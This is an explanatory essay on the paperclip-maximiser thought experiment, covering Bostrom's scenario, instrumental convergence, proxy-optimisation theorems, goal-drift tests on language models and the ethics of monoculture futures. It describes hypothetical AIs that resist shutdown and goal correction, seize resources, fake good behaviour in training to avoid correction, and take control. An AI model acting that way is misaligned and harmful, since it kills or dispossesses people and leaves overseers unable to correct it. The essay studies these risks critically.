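# What a paperclip-style catastrophe would destroy besides human lives

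## What is a paperclip maximiser, and what could it destroy besides lives?

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined, very capable AI whose only final goal is to make as many as possible of something people consider almost worthless, usually paperclips. In the story, the AI turns Earth, and then whatever else it can reach, into paperclips and paperclip factories, and everyone dies in the process. Philosophers and AI researchers have used the story since 2003 to argue that great intelligence would not by itself give a machine aims that people could share.

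The deaths alone would make such an event a catastrophe. People who agree about the deaths can still disagree about whether it would destroy anything else. The other possible losses range from familiar things, such as friendship and music, to what might have existed in the future.

### Bostrom's scenario

The best-known version of the scenario comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It takes up two brief passages of the paper, which Bostrom presents as a cartoonish sketch of a few ideas. The paper is about superintelligence, which he defines as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it is good at only one thing, nor does a corporation, because its parts are not integrated closely enough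 to count as one intellect.

Bostrom first mentions paperclips when warning against assuming that machines have human motives. He observes that humans are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal and no wish to rebel. It could just as well have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal. Later writers call the underlying idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence has no intrinsic connection to its final goals, so a highly intelligent agent won't necessarily have decent ones.

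The second passage describes how developing superintelligence could go wrong. The builders might make a machine that serves only themselves. Or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing the goal system and build a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips. It then starts to transform "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities". Nobody in the paperclip case is malicious, and the machine has no defect in the ordinary sense, since it pursues its goal very well. People could not easily stop it either. Bostrom thinks that the first superintelligence might have no rival, in which case it could kill other agents, persuade them to act differently or block their interference. He also expects it to develop technologies such as self-reproducing interstellar probes and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power.

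Readers reasonably infer human deaths from the conversion of the whole planet, but the paperclip passage doesn't mention any. In the paper's next sentence, Bostrom writes that a subtler mistake could lead to a "false utopia", which people today might judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. This could happen without anyone dying. It is an early description of what later writers call value lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future and can no longer change. Concern about losses other than lives is therefore as old as the published scenario.

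Sources disagree about who first thought of the paperclip example. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits Bostrom's paper. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI goals, traces the example to a message that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians internet mailing list.

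Yudkowsky is also among the editors of the most exact definition, in LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*. On this definition the agent always takes the action that it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips, and each paperclip counts for as many seconds as it lasts. If there are n paperclips in the whole history of the universe, and they last t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ seconds, then the agent's utility, its score for that history, is

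U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Because this sum is linear, the trillionth paperclip adds as much as an equally durable first one, and no number is ever enough. The sum runs over the lifetime of the universe, so the agent has no date on which to stop. It counts only paperclips, so a forest or a child adds nothing to the total except as material or as help. LessWrong allows for an agent too limited to find the best plan, provided that whenever it has compared two actions, it prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

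### Two readings

Many people take the story to be about a bad instruction. Somebody tells the machine to make paperclips but forgets to say how many or what harm to avoid, and the machine follows the instruction literally. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that people gave the AI the wrong goal. The story resembles old tales of wishes granted too literally, and Bostrom's remark that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it", encourages the comparison.

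According to the Alignment Forum entry, Yudkowsky has since said that he intended a different lesson. In his version, the developers gave the AI a goal other than making paperclips, perhaps a sensible one, but its internal processes settled on a goal that looks completely arbitrary to humans. This failure of inner alignment is possible because training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training. For example, a pupil who wants to understand history and a pupil who wants to please the teacher may hand in identical essays all year and start to behave differently only after the teacher leaves.

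On this second reading, the paperclip stands for any worthless pattern. The entry therefore now calls the machine a squiggle maximiser, after tiny molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips. The squiggles are tiny because, if every instance of a pattern scores one point, an agent can score more points from the same matter by making each instance as small as the pattern allows.

The two readings call for different precautions. Better wording might prevent the first failure, but the second can follow from a faultless instruction. The readings also differ in what is lost. In the first, the machine carries on with a task that once had a use, since the person who ordered paperclips presumably wanted to hold papers together. No one ever had a use for the squiggles in the second, so any human purpose lost there is the one behind whatever the developers had really asked for. The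 world ends up in the same state under both readings, and most of the arguments about loss concern that state.

### Why the machine takes everything and resists correction

Something has final value for a person who values it for its own sake, and instrumental value for a person who values it as a means to something else. Someone who buys a train ticket to visit a friend values the ticket instrumentally, and no longer needs it if the friend offers a lift. The friendship has final value for most people, since they would not give it up for a more efficient source of the same benefits. Many things have both kinds of value, as cooking does for people who enjoy it and also need to eat. For the paperclip maximiser, only paperclips have final value, and everything else, including the machine's own continued existence, has at most instrumental value.

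Agents with very different final goals can still need the same means. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines a convergent instrumental strategy as a class of the strategies open to an agent that contains the best strategy for most goals that can be described compactly. A machine that makes paperclips, one that makes diamonds and one that only keeps a single button pressed have unrelated goals, yet the same intermediate steps would serve all of them.

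Tarsney sets out the usual candidates for what would serve a paperclip maximiser's goal. A machine that no longer exists makes no paperclips, so staying in existence serves the goal. So does acquiring matter, energy, information and greater intelligence. The machine also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to getting rid of paperclips, since the world would probably end up with fewer of them. Humans come into conflict with such a machine because they might switch it off or alter it, and because they live on, and are made of, matter it can use.

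Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on not to rid itself of its friendliness deliberately, and he saw this as grounds for hope. If your top goal is X, he reasoned, it is irrational to turn yourself into someone who wants Y when that would make X less likely. A friend who really cares about you, for example, also wants to go on caring. The same reasoning applies equally to a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips. Bostrom limited the argument to agents with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, and he doubted that people are such agents, because human minds have competing drives and ideals.

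Researchers disagree about how far the argument extends beyond such simple cases. Tarsney discusses two recent sceptics. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count the pursuit of power among them, and David Thorstad found that the formal proofs in the machine-learning literature do not establish what their authors thought they did. Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the idea. He models ignorance about an agent's goals as a random choice of utility function, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks what such an agent would be more likely than not to pursue. In this model, power is a convergent goal, though how strongly depends on how power is defined. But he also proves that in many situations an agent's options cannot be ranked by power without knowing its final goals, so the result predicts nothing in those situations. It predicts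 more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

The paperclip maximiser is an agent of this last kind, because its goal and strength are premises of the story. A limited goal, such as making one box of paperclips by Friday, would give it much less reason to take over a planet. The sceptical arguments therefore weaken the claim that real AI systems will tend to behave this way more than they weaken the story's logic.

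### A thought experiment

People who use the paperclip example do not expect it to happen literally. According to the Alignment Forum entry, paperclips suited the purpose because no one was likely to build such a machine, and because they carry little emotional charge, unlike a goal such as winning a war. Bostrom did not offer the scenario as a forecast either. He ended his paper by arguing that the overall risk to humanity seemed lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, since it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology weapons.

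The details of the story can vary. In the common version, the machine repeatedly improves its own intelligence until it far exceeds ours. The Alignment Forum entry also describes a version without that step, in which society has already handed so much to automated systems that a barely general AI can take over the rest by some fairly narrow trick. The goal can vary too, and even a worthwhile one can lead to catastrophe if it is the AI's only goal. An AI trying to eliminate cancer could succeed by vaporising every human being, and one trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn all available matter into computer processors.

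Because paperclips are worth so little, the example makes it easier to assess what would be lost. If the machine had filled space with hospitals or symphonies, one would have to weigh their value against what it destroyed. With paperclips there is almost nothing to weigh against the loss, provided that the machine's own existence has no value, which some philosophers would contest.

### Proxies, rankings and the list of losses

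A proxy is a simpler target that an optimiser pursues in place of everything its makers care about. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and a school that cares only about marks can raise them by dropping every subject that is not on the exam. In an example that the Alignment Forum entry takes from Yudkowsky, an AI's makers give it the goal of increasing the number of smiles because smiles usually go with happiness. The AI could reach that goal by reshaping human faces, or by covering the galaxy with tiny smiling ones. The paperclip goal is hardly a proxy for human welfare, which is one reason the smile example is often more instructive.

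An axiology is a theory of which states of the world are better than others. Suppose two towns are equally happy, but only one has a library and people who read. Someone who thinks only happiness matters will rank the towns as equal, while someone who also values knowledge for its own sake will rank the town with the library higher. Calling an outcome a loss means ranking it below some alternative, so every claim about what a paperclip maximiser would destroy relies on an axiology, even if its author doesn't state one.

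The possible losses are these:

- Everyone alive at the time would lose their life.
- The many different things that people value for their own sake, from love and learning to jokes, would disappear together, and the claim known as the fragility of value is that goals much closer to ours than paperclips could have almost the same result.
- No one would remain who could notice that the goal was wrong and change it.
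- The task would continue after the human purpose that gave it a point had gone, like a bakery whose ovens run on in an empty town.
- The good lives and achievements that might have filled a very long future would never come about, and this would include the squandering of resources in space that goes by the name of astronomical waste.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone who believes that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for some actual person will grant the first item and deny the last, because people who never exist cannot miss anything. Someone who values only happiness for its own sake may hold that the last item outweighs all the others, yet not regret the loss of variety as such. A person could value the ability to correct a goal only because it prevents disasters, or could value it for its own sake as part of self-government. In the bakery case,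 a person could think that a purpose lapses when the people who had it die, and that their deaths are the only thing that has gone wrong.

The losses can also occur separately. In Bostrom's false utopia, people keep their lives but lose some of the goods, and probably the means of getting them back. An asteroid could end human lives and the human future without any machine pursuing a wrong goal. But the losses can't simply be added together, because they overlap. Much of what would make a long future good is the friendship, learning and variety in the second item, so counting both at full weight would count part of the loss twice.

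## Why does maximising one thing destroy the other things people value?

A machine that counts only paperclips has no reason to protect music or friendship. That alone doesn't mean it would destroy them, since opera survives even though most people never think about it. The machine's indifference is an even weaker reason to conclude that a machine with nearly the right values would do almost as much damage. Both conclusions depend on what happens when a powerful agent pursues one target as hard as it can with limited resources, which researchers have recently tried to work out mathematically.

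### Yudkowsky's claim

The claim that value is fragile comes from Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that unless the goals that shape the future inherit human morality reliably and in detail, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth". People value many things for their own sake, and Yudkowsky thinks some of these dimensions of value are so important that losing just one would ruin the rest.

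Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has learned almost everything about which feelings people enjoy, except that the feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but it has done neither. He also imagines a machine that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though he says he doesn't know whether such a machine is possible. Another example is a mind that never gets bored. He thinks each of these minds would produce a nearly worthless future, even though its goal is almost right.

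Yudkowsky thinks the future could lose some things people value and still be good. Without cinnamon, for example, it would presumably be only slightly poorer. It need not look human either, and he says he would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand. But he thinks such a galaxy would come about only if something with power over the future wanted it, because valuable things appear when an agent that values them acts to create them.

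That last step is open to question, because a future that nobody steers towards human values might still contain some of what people value by accident, just as a meadow can be full of flowers that nobody planted. Yudkowsky refers readers to his earlier essays for most of the argument supporting this step. Competition for resources could rule out such accidents. If a powerful agent wants something without limit and can use the meadow's land to get more of it, the flowers will not last.

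### Why omitted goods fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this competition. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, such as health, knowledge and beauty. Each attribute has a numerical level with a lowest possible value, and a higher level is always better. Resources are limited, which the model represents with a cost function C. C increases whenever any attribute increases, and only states of the world with C ≤ 0 are possible.

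The person cannot change the world directly and has to work through a robot. Since nobody can write down everything that matters, the person gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world little by little, and the proxy score approaches the highest level the limits allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level.

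The proof is short. Suppose that the final state still contains some beauty above the minimum, and that beauty is not in the proxy.

1. The robot could reduce beauty slightly. This would free some resources, because every attribute costs something.
2. The proxy score would stay the same, because it does not depend on beauty.
3. The robot could spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy does include.
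4. The score would then be higher than before, so the supposed final state did not have the highest possible score after all.

The same reasoning applies to any omitted attribute and any amount above the minimum, however small. The robot sacrifices beauty because the resources beauty requires would always do more for the robot's objective if used elsewhere, not because it is hostile to beauty.

The argument that maximising one thing destroys the others depends largely on the assumption that every attribute competes with the others for resources. In real life, some goods help to produce others. A factory owner who cares only about output will still feed the workers, because hungry workers produce less. Such goods survive as long as they remain the best means to the machine's goal. The superintelligence in Bostrom's story could probably build better workers than human beings, and would then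 have no further reason to feed anyone.

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the proof doesn't require people to value what the proxy measures, so it covers paperclips as well as narrower versions of human welfare. The paperclip goal is the extreme case, in which the proxy omits everything people care about for its own sake.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is less extreme: a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, and limited resources mean that their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. When the system optimises this proxy,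 total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of attributes.

Suppose no attribute can go below zero. The best possible arrangement gives each of the four attributes a level of 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. That loss is serious, but it leaves much more than a future with almost nothing of worth would.

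### Happiness and beauty

Neth uses a smaller example that shows what the outcome depends on. Let x be the amount of happiness in the world and y the amount of beauty. Neither can go below zero, and the limit on resources is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Neth takes the true value of the world to be x + y, where x is the amount of happiness and y is the amount of beauty. The limit is that 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20, so each further unit of happiness or beauty uses up twice as much of it as the one before. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of about 6.64. But suppose beauty is too hard to measure, so the machine maximises happiness alone and ends with no beauty. Since 2^0 = 1, this leaves 2^x = 19, so happiness, and therefore the total, is about 4.25.

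Whether the machine has made things worse depends on where the world started. If it started with 3 units of each good, the total has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 units of each, the total has risen from 4 to 4.25, although the same resources could have produced 6.64.

How far the machine has gone also matters. Suppose it starts with 3 units of each good, uses up the spare resources first, and only then begins to trade beauty for happiness. The table shows this process from start to end, and its last column uses the product of the two goods instead of Neth's sum.

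| Stage | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | Sum (x + y) | Product (xy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 10.75 |
| One unit of beauty gone | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Two units gone | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 4.17 |
| End | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 0 |

At first the machine improves the world by either standard. After that, each unit of beauty it gives up adds less happiness, from about 0.42 units for the first to only 0.08 for the last. A person who cared about both goods would stop long before the end, but the machine's score rises at every step.

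Adding the two goods means that enough happiness can make up for any shortage of beauty, while multiplying them means that neither is worth anything without the other. The product ends at zero wherever the world starts, even in the case with 2 units of each, where the sum went up. If the machine gained more resources by expanding into space, raising the limit from 20 to 65, it would end with 6 units of happiness and no beauty. The sum would be back at 6, but the product would still be zero.

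In the recommendation service example, too, if designers who care about four attributes leave out only one, the sum ends at about 17.3 out of a possible 20, but the product ends at zero.

Yudkowsky's claim is therefore partly about how different goods combine. If losing one good can make the future nearly worthless, that good must work more like a factor in a product than an item in a sum. Consciousness is a plausible example, unlike cinnamon, because many people think a beautiful world is worth little if nobody ever experiences it. The theorem can show that an omitted good will disappear, but we need a theory of value to judge how much less everything else would then be worth.

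### When is the result worse than the present?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result, that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, under a condition that Neth calls Compactness. The condition concerns the set of states that are possible with the available resources and reach at least a given level of utility, ignoring for now the lowest possible level of each attribute. For every level of utility, this set must be closed, meaning it contains its own boundary, and bounded, meaning it does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns and rising resource requirements both tend to make this true.

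Given Compactness, the robot eventually pushes utility below any level you choose, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without Compactness, an incomplete proxy may be harmless. In one of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. If neither good can go below zero, the robot ends with 5 units of y and none of x, which gives the highest possible value, 10.

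Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it does not guarantee that optimisation makes things worse than they were. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness, yet a world that starts with 2 units of each good ends up better off, because beauty cannot fall below zero. It is too strong because it rules out every utility function that has a lowest value. Neth shows this by replacing x + y with

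1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

This function ranks all states in the same order as the sum, but its values lie between 0 and 1. The machine makes the same mistake as before, and Compactness no longer holds.

This second objection matters for the paperclip case. A universe of paperclips contains no friendship or knowledge, but zero seems to be the natural minimum for most things people value. Suffering is different because there could always be more of it, but a universe with nobody in it contains no suffering either. A person who cares only about preventing suffering may think that very little has been lost. So the useful question is whether a world with none of the omitted goods is worse than the world we have now.

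Neth proposes two conditions that fit this question better. Minimal Balance holds when every best possible state contains more than the minimum of at least one good that the proxy omits. A machine that maximises the proxy will then always miss the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance is stronger. It holds when the present world contains more than the minimum of some omitted good, and every possible world with only the minimum of that good is worse than the present. The machine will then eventually make things worse than they are today.

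A university department that counts publications might do well to publish more papers, even if each is slightly less significant. But if its papers have no significance at all, no number of them will make its research better than it is now, as Actual Balance requires. Neth compares this with Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody put it there.

He also measures the loss in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best possible state and the one the machine produces, about 2.4 units in the happiness and beauty example. Actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting state and the one the machine produces. It is 1.75 if the world starts with 3 units of each good and −0.25, a gain, if it starts with 2.

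Minimal Balance requires only the idea of a best state, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, which can be incomplete. Because neither condition requires people to put exact numbers on value, both are easier to accept for anyone who doubts that friendship and knowledge can be measured on a common scale.

Actual Balance is easy to believe in the paperclip case, because the present world contains some love and some learning, and almost everyone would rank it above a world with neither. Actual Balance is harder to judge when the machine's goal is nearly right. If a machine secured health, happiness and knowledge for everyone but left no beauty anywhere, people would disagree about whether the result was worse than the present or much better.

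These theorems all concern the long run, and Neth stresses that they don't show how soon optimising a proxy starts to do harm. It may do a lot of good before then. He cites work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who likewise saw results improve and then worsen when they trained AI systems against a simplified measure of what people wanted.

### Every good included, but wrongly weighted

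*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that including everything people value in a machine's goals does not always protect those things. In one of the paper's models, the machine cares about exactly the same attributes as people do and always prefers more of each. It differs from people only in how much of one attribute it would give up to get more of another.

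Such a machine heads for a state in which no attribute can go up unless another goes down. Economists call the set of these states the Pareto frontier, and it can include states where some attributes are very high and others very low. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate even one state on the frontier at or below a certain level, some proxy that includes every attribute will lead the machine to a result at or below that level. The converse also holds, so if people rate every state on the frontier above that level, no such proxy will lead to a result that bad.

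For example, an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant might care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and have accurate information about both. It could still end up serving as many meals as possible and giving up satisfaction completely.

In Neth's example, at least, a small mistake in the weights does little harm. If the machine counts each unit of happiness as worth two units of beauty, it ends with about 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty. The sum is 6.47, slightly below the best possible 6.64, and the product is about 7 per cent below its best. But if the machine counts happiness as worth 20 times as much as beauty, it ends with no beauty, and the product falls to zero.

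Cross and colleagues also study proxies that match human values almost everywhere. In a railway example, two trains approach a junction where an agent controls two sets of points. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting rated 0 causes a crash. The agent gives the first three the same ratings but rates the crash at 1. In a test that samples all four settings equally, the agent would match people's ratings 75 per cent of the time, but it would still choose the crash.

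A more general theorem covers worlds that vary continuously. A standard might require the machine's ratings to stay within a set tolerance of human ratings in all but a small fraction of cases. However small that fraction is, some proxy will meet the standard and still lead to the worst possible outcome. Cross and colleagues construct one by taking the human ratings and adding a very thin spike at the worst state. A sampling test cannot reliably detect such a thin spike, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser will find it.

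These results show that harmful proxies exist, not that anyone is likely to build one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural. To estimate the likelihood, they would need to know how probable it is that training produces each possible proxy. A common suggestion is that training favours simple proxies, but they note that the estimate can then be arbitrarily high or low, depending on how you measure simplicity. The theorems are good evidence against the claim that an AI is safe because it passed a test of agreement with human values, but much weaker evidence that a carefully trained machine would ruin the future.

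### How near is near enough?

A proxy does protect against disaster if it is close to the human rating for every state. Suppose the two never differ by more than some small amount ε. The state the machine chooses must score at least as high on the proxy as the state people would like best. Each of these two scores can be wrong by at most ε, so the machine's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best by the human rating. A real disaster therefore requires the proxy to be badly wrong about some state, as the railway agent's proxy is about the crash.

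People can't easily tell whether a proxy has this property, because they can only check it in situations they can sample or imagine. A very powerful optimiser may create situations unlike any of these.

Machines may also not make the mistakes in Yudkowsky's examples. His imaginary designers leave out a value completely, as people tend to do when they write a list. Modern AI systems learn from many examples instead, and may make smaller mistakes. Someone describing a face in words could easily forget to mention nostrils, but an image generator trained on photographs rarely leaves them out. Its faces may be slightly odd and still look like faces. A machine that learned human values in a similar way might produce a future that people would find wonderful, even if it were not the best possible one.

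The comparison is encouraging but incomplete. An image generator usually produces typical faces, while a maximiser looks for the most extreme example of whatever it values. When researchers search for the picture that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise that means nothing to a person. If a machine's idea of a good life had the same weakness, the life it rated highest might be just as unrecognisable. A failure of inner alignment could be worse. If a machine behaved well during training only to avoid correction, training would have stopped improving its goals, and they might not be even roughly right.

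### How hard does the machine push?

Much of the danger comes from maximising rather than from having an imperfect goal. Suppose the world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, and the machine has to raise happiness only to 3.5. It can do so without reducing beauty. Beauty starts to fall when the machine keeps raising happiness after the spare resources have run out. Cross and colleagues therefore recommend research on designs such as the quantiliser, which picks from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one.

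A powerful AI might also have many goals, some of them easy to satisfy. Imagine one that cares mainly about paperclips but slightly about human flourishing, and that values flourishing with diminishing returns. If it spends c units of resources on paperclips and h units on people, suppose that it maximises

c + w ln h

where w is a small number and ln is the natural logarithm. An extra unit spent on people is worth w/h to the machine, and an extra unit spent on paperclips is worth 1. The machine does best when these are equal, which means that h = w. People get a fixed amount of resources and the paperclips get the rest. If w is enough to run a planet, humanity could live well on Earth while the machine converted everything else. A little kindness in the machine's goals could thus prevent the deaths without saving most of what the future might have contained.

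The paperclip example can also make values look more fragile than they are. Paperclips are so far from anything people care about that even a half-hearted paperclip maker would produce almost nothing of value. But an assistant with a slightly odd idea of honesty might behave much like an honest one except under extreme pressure.

Several powerful AIs instead of one would not obviously help. If each took a share of the universe and maximised its own goal there, the result could be regions of staples and drawing pins next to the paperclips. Rivalry might stop any of them from going to extremes, but it is unclear why that would leave more of what people value.

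Fragility is also better evidence of what an AI would do after taking control than of whether it would try. If taking control were easy enough, an AI might do it just to get from 99 to 100 per cent of what it wanted. If the attempt were risky, fragility would matter because a future arranged entirely for human benefit might contain almost nothing the AI valued, which would give it more to gain from trying. Two groups of people with slightly different values could have a similar conflict.

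### Tests on language models

Current AI agents can lose track of a goal, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report* (2025), which tested agents built on language models, found substantial drift in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet in tests that involved switching goals. The agents drifted more by failing to act than by taking wrong actions. They drifted very little when their goal was strongly worded and they faced only pressure from others to abandon it, because they could repeat the pattern of their earlier answers.

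*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes similar tests in which newer models trade stocks. These models were generally better at resisting pressure, but many drifted after taking over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted from its goal. More explicit instructions helped some models in this test. Another test gave the models a record of their own earlier work pursuing profit and checked whether they could switch to an opposing environmental goal. The results varied widely between model families, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering was good at switching.

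*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a third paper, comes closer to the idea of one goal crowding out others. It defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. In one of its examples, several agents work together on a question, and the agent that checks the answers keeps rejecting them. Checking is useful, but when it dominates the task, the repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure.

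These findings give only limited support to the fragility argument. The first two papers test whether an agent stays with its assigned goal, not whether it can balance several goals, and the endless checking in the third wastes effort on a single task. Drift is also in some ways the opposite of the paperclip problem, since a paperclip maximiser is dangerous partly because it always keeps to its goal. A more direct test would give an agent several equally important goals, each with diminishing returns, and see whether it sacrificed all but one.

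### Protecting what the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to prevent the loss, one of which is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that the proxy omits. If the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, every improvement in the score is then a real improvement. But people would have to protect many things that they have not managed to write down.

The other method is to let people change the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most for the resources they take. In Neth's example, people would switch from happiness to beauty once the same resources would improve the world more by adding beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the world can keep getting better this way if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react. Combining the two methods can even lead to the best possible state.

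Neth doubts that people could follow this plan, because it requires them to measure every attribute and its importance, and they adopted a proxy because they could not do that. He suggests a more modest approach called chill optimisation. People let the machine pursue the best proxy they have, stop it if life seems to be getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They need only a general sense of whether things are improving, though even that may come too late if the harm is slow to appear or has several possible causes. They also need a machine that will let them switch it off.

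If AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends largely on whether people can correct them faster than their influence grows. A slightly wrong goal may do little harm if people notice it while they can still change it. The paperclip maximiser resists any such change, and nobody can attempt one after it has killed everyone.

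## Would endless copies of one good thing be enough?

Suppose that instead of paperclips, the machine fills the universe with the best experience any mind could have. It works out how to produce that experience with the least matter and energy, then makes as many copies as it can. Every mind is as happy as a mind can be. Such a future is a monoculture, meaning that it consists almost entirely of copies of one kind of life or experience, however good.

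If a future of endless copies of one happy experience lacks nothing important, a paperclip catastrophe would ultimately be a loss of happiness, and friendship, learning and music matter only because they make someone happy. If that future does lack something important, the variety of good things is itself part of what the catastrophe would destroy.

### Boredom

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagined a mind without boredom that replays "a single highly optimized experience" until the end of time. He had explained boredom as a value shortly before, in *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009), where he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities he would put first.

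Boredom in this sense is a taste for novelty, and it doesn't apply to everything. Nobody wants to tire of breathing, because we have to keep breathing to do anything else. Nobody should want to tire of thinking either, because there are endless new thoughts to have. Yudkowsky suggests that novelty belongs to activities between these two, such as games, songs and discoveries. Playing one level of a video game forever would be boring, and changing the shade of a few pixels each time would not make it a new game.

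He believes that evolution gave people this taste for novelty because exploring was useful, but that people now value it for its own sake. A machine could explore efficiently without it, and would stop when exploring was no longer useful.

Some of his readers doubted that the taste for variety is so central. One said that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and another that some people play the same racing game thousands of times. But even these people are not asking to repeat one identical race forever.

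A more serious limitation is that the example describes repetition within one mind's life, whereas a monoculture could consist of countless separate minds that each have the experience once. To show that this future lacks something, we have to argue that variety matters across lives as well as within them.

According to the principle of plenitude, a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create many kinds of worthwhile life, not just the best kind. The philosopher William MacAskill connects the principle with Plato, Plotinus, Leibniz and Lovejoy in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). The principle only partly supports the case against filling the world with copies of one good thing, because a civilisation with limited resources, unlike an all-powerful creator, has to make fewer of the best lives to leave room for other kinds.

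### Why most theories prefer the copies

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, no two people are much alike, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same character and life history. MacAskill thinks Variety is better. He then shows that two principles, which almost all prominent theories of population ethics accept, imply that Homogeneity is better.

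- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same individuals, everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second, and someone is better off, then the first is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose that Variety contains three people, with welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10.

1. Raise everyone to 10 and change nothing else about them. By Pareto, the new world, Variety*, is better than Variety.
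2. Variety* has three people at level 10, and so does Homogeneity. By Anonymity, the two are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

The total view, which ranks worlds by their total wellbeing, implies the same verdict directly, because 30 is more than 27. Ranking them by average wellbeing does too, because 10 is more than 9. A concern for equality doesn't count against Homogeneity either, since everyone in it is equally well off. If a theory takes only welfare levels into account, it makes no difference that the people in one world are all alike.

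This hardly matters today, because nobody can copy a life, and governments that have tried to make people alike have usually made them worse off too. Digital minds could change that. If people could search through possible minds for the one that yields the most welfare per unit of resources, and then copy it perfectly, most existing theories would recommend making almost nothing else. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. (If several kinds of mind tied for first place, the total view would permit a mixture, but it would not regard the mixture as any better.)

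The result depends partly on what makes a life go well. In a comment on MacAskill's reply to critics of *The Saturation View*, a reader points out that welfare may depend on more than what happens inside a person's head. If friendship between people who differ is part of a good life, then a world of clones would have less welfare than MacAskill stipulates. To reach that level, the builders would have to copy whole communities, or perhaps a much-improved Earth. The reader does not find a universe of such Earths obviously worse than a more varied one. The proof still holds for any two worlds with the stated welfare levels, but much of the bleakness seems to come from imagining copies of something small.

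### Four arguments for variety

The first argument is a thought experiment about a moment of love or creative insight far better than anything anyone has yet felt. Another possible moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to create. A world devoted to maximising welfare would repeat the second moment almost without end, and the first would never happen. This feels like a tremendous loss to MacAskill.

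A commenter, JKM, responds to MacAskill's announcement of *The Saturation View* (2026) by replacing the wonderful moments with tortures. JKM asks whether it would be better to alternate the worst possible torture with a slightly less bad one, or to have only the less bad one. JKM would choose only the less bad one every time, giving no credit for variety. Anyone who thinks variety matters among joys but not among tortures needs to explain the difference.

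The second argument starts from what you would want in a single life. If you could live for an enormously long time, you would probably choose many different wonderful experiences over one repeated for ever, even if you were guaranteed never to feel bored. Philosophers including C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare have suggested judging a world impartially by imagining that you will live every life in it, one after another. If you would want variety across those lives, you have a reason to want it in the world.

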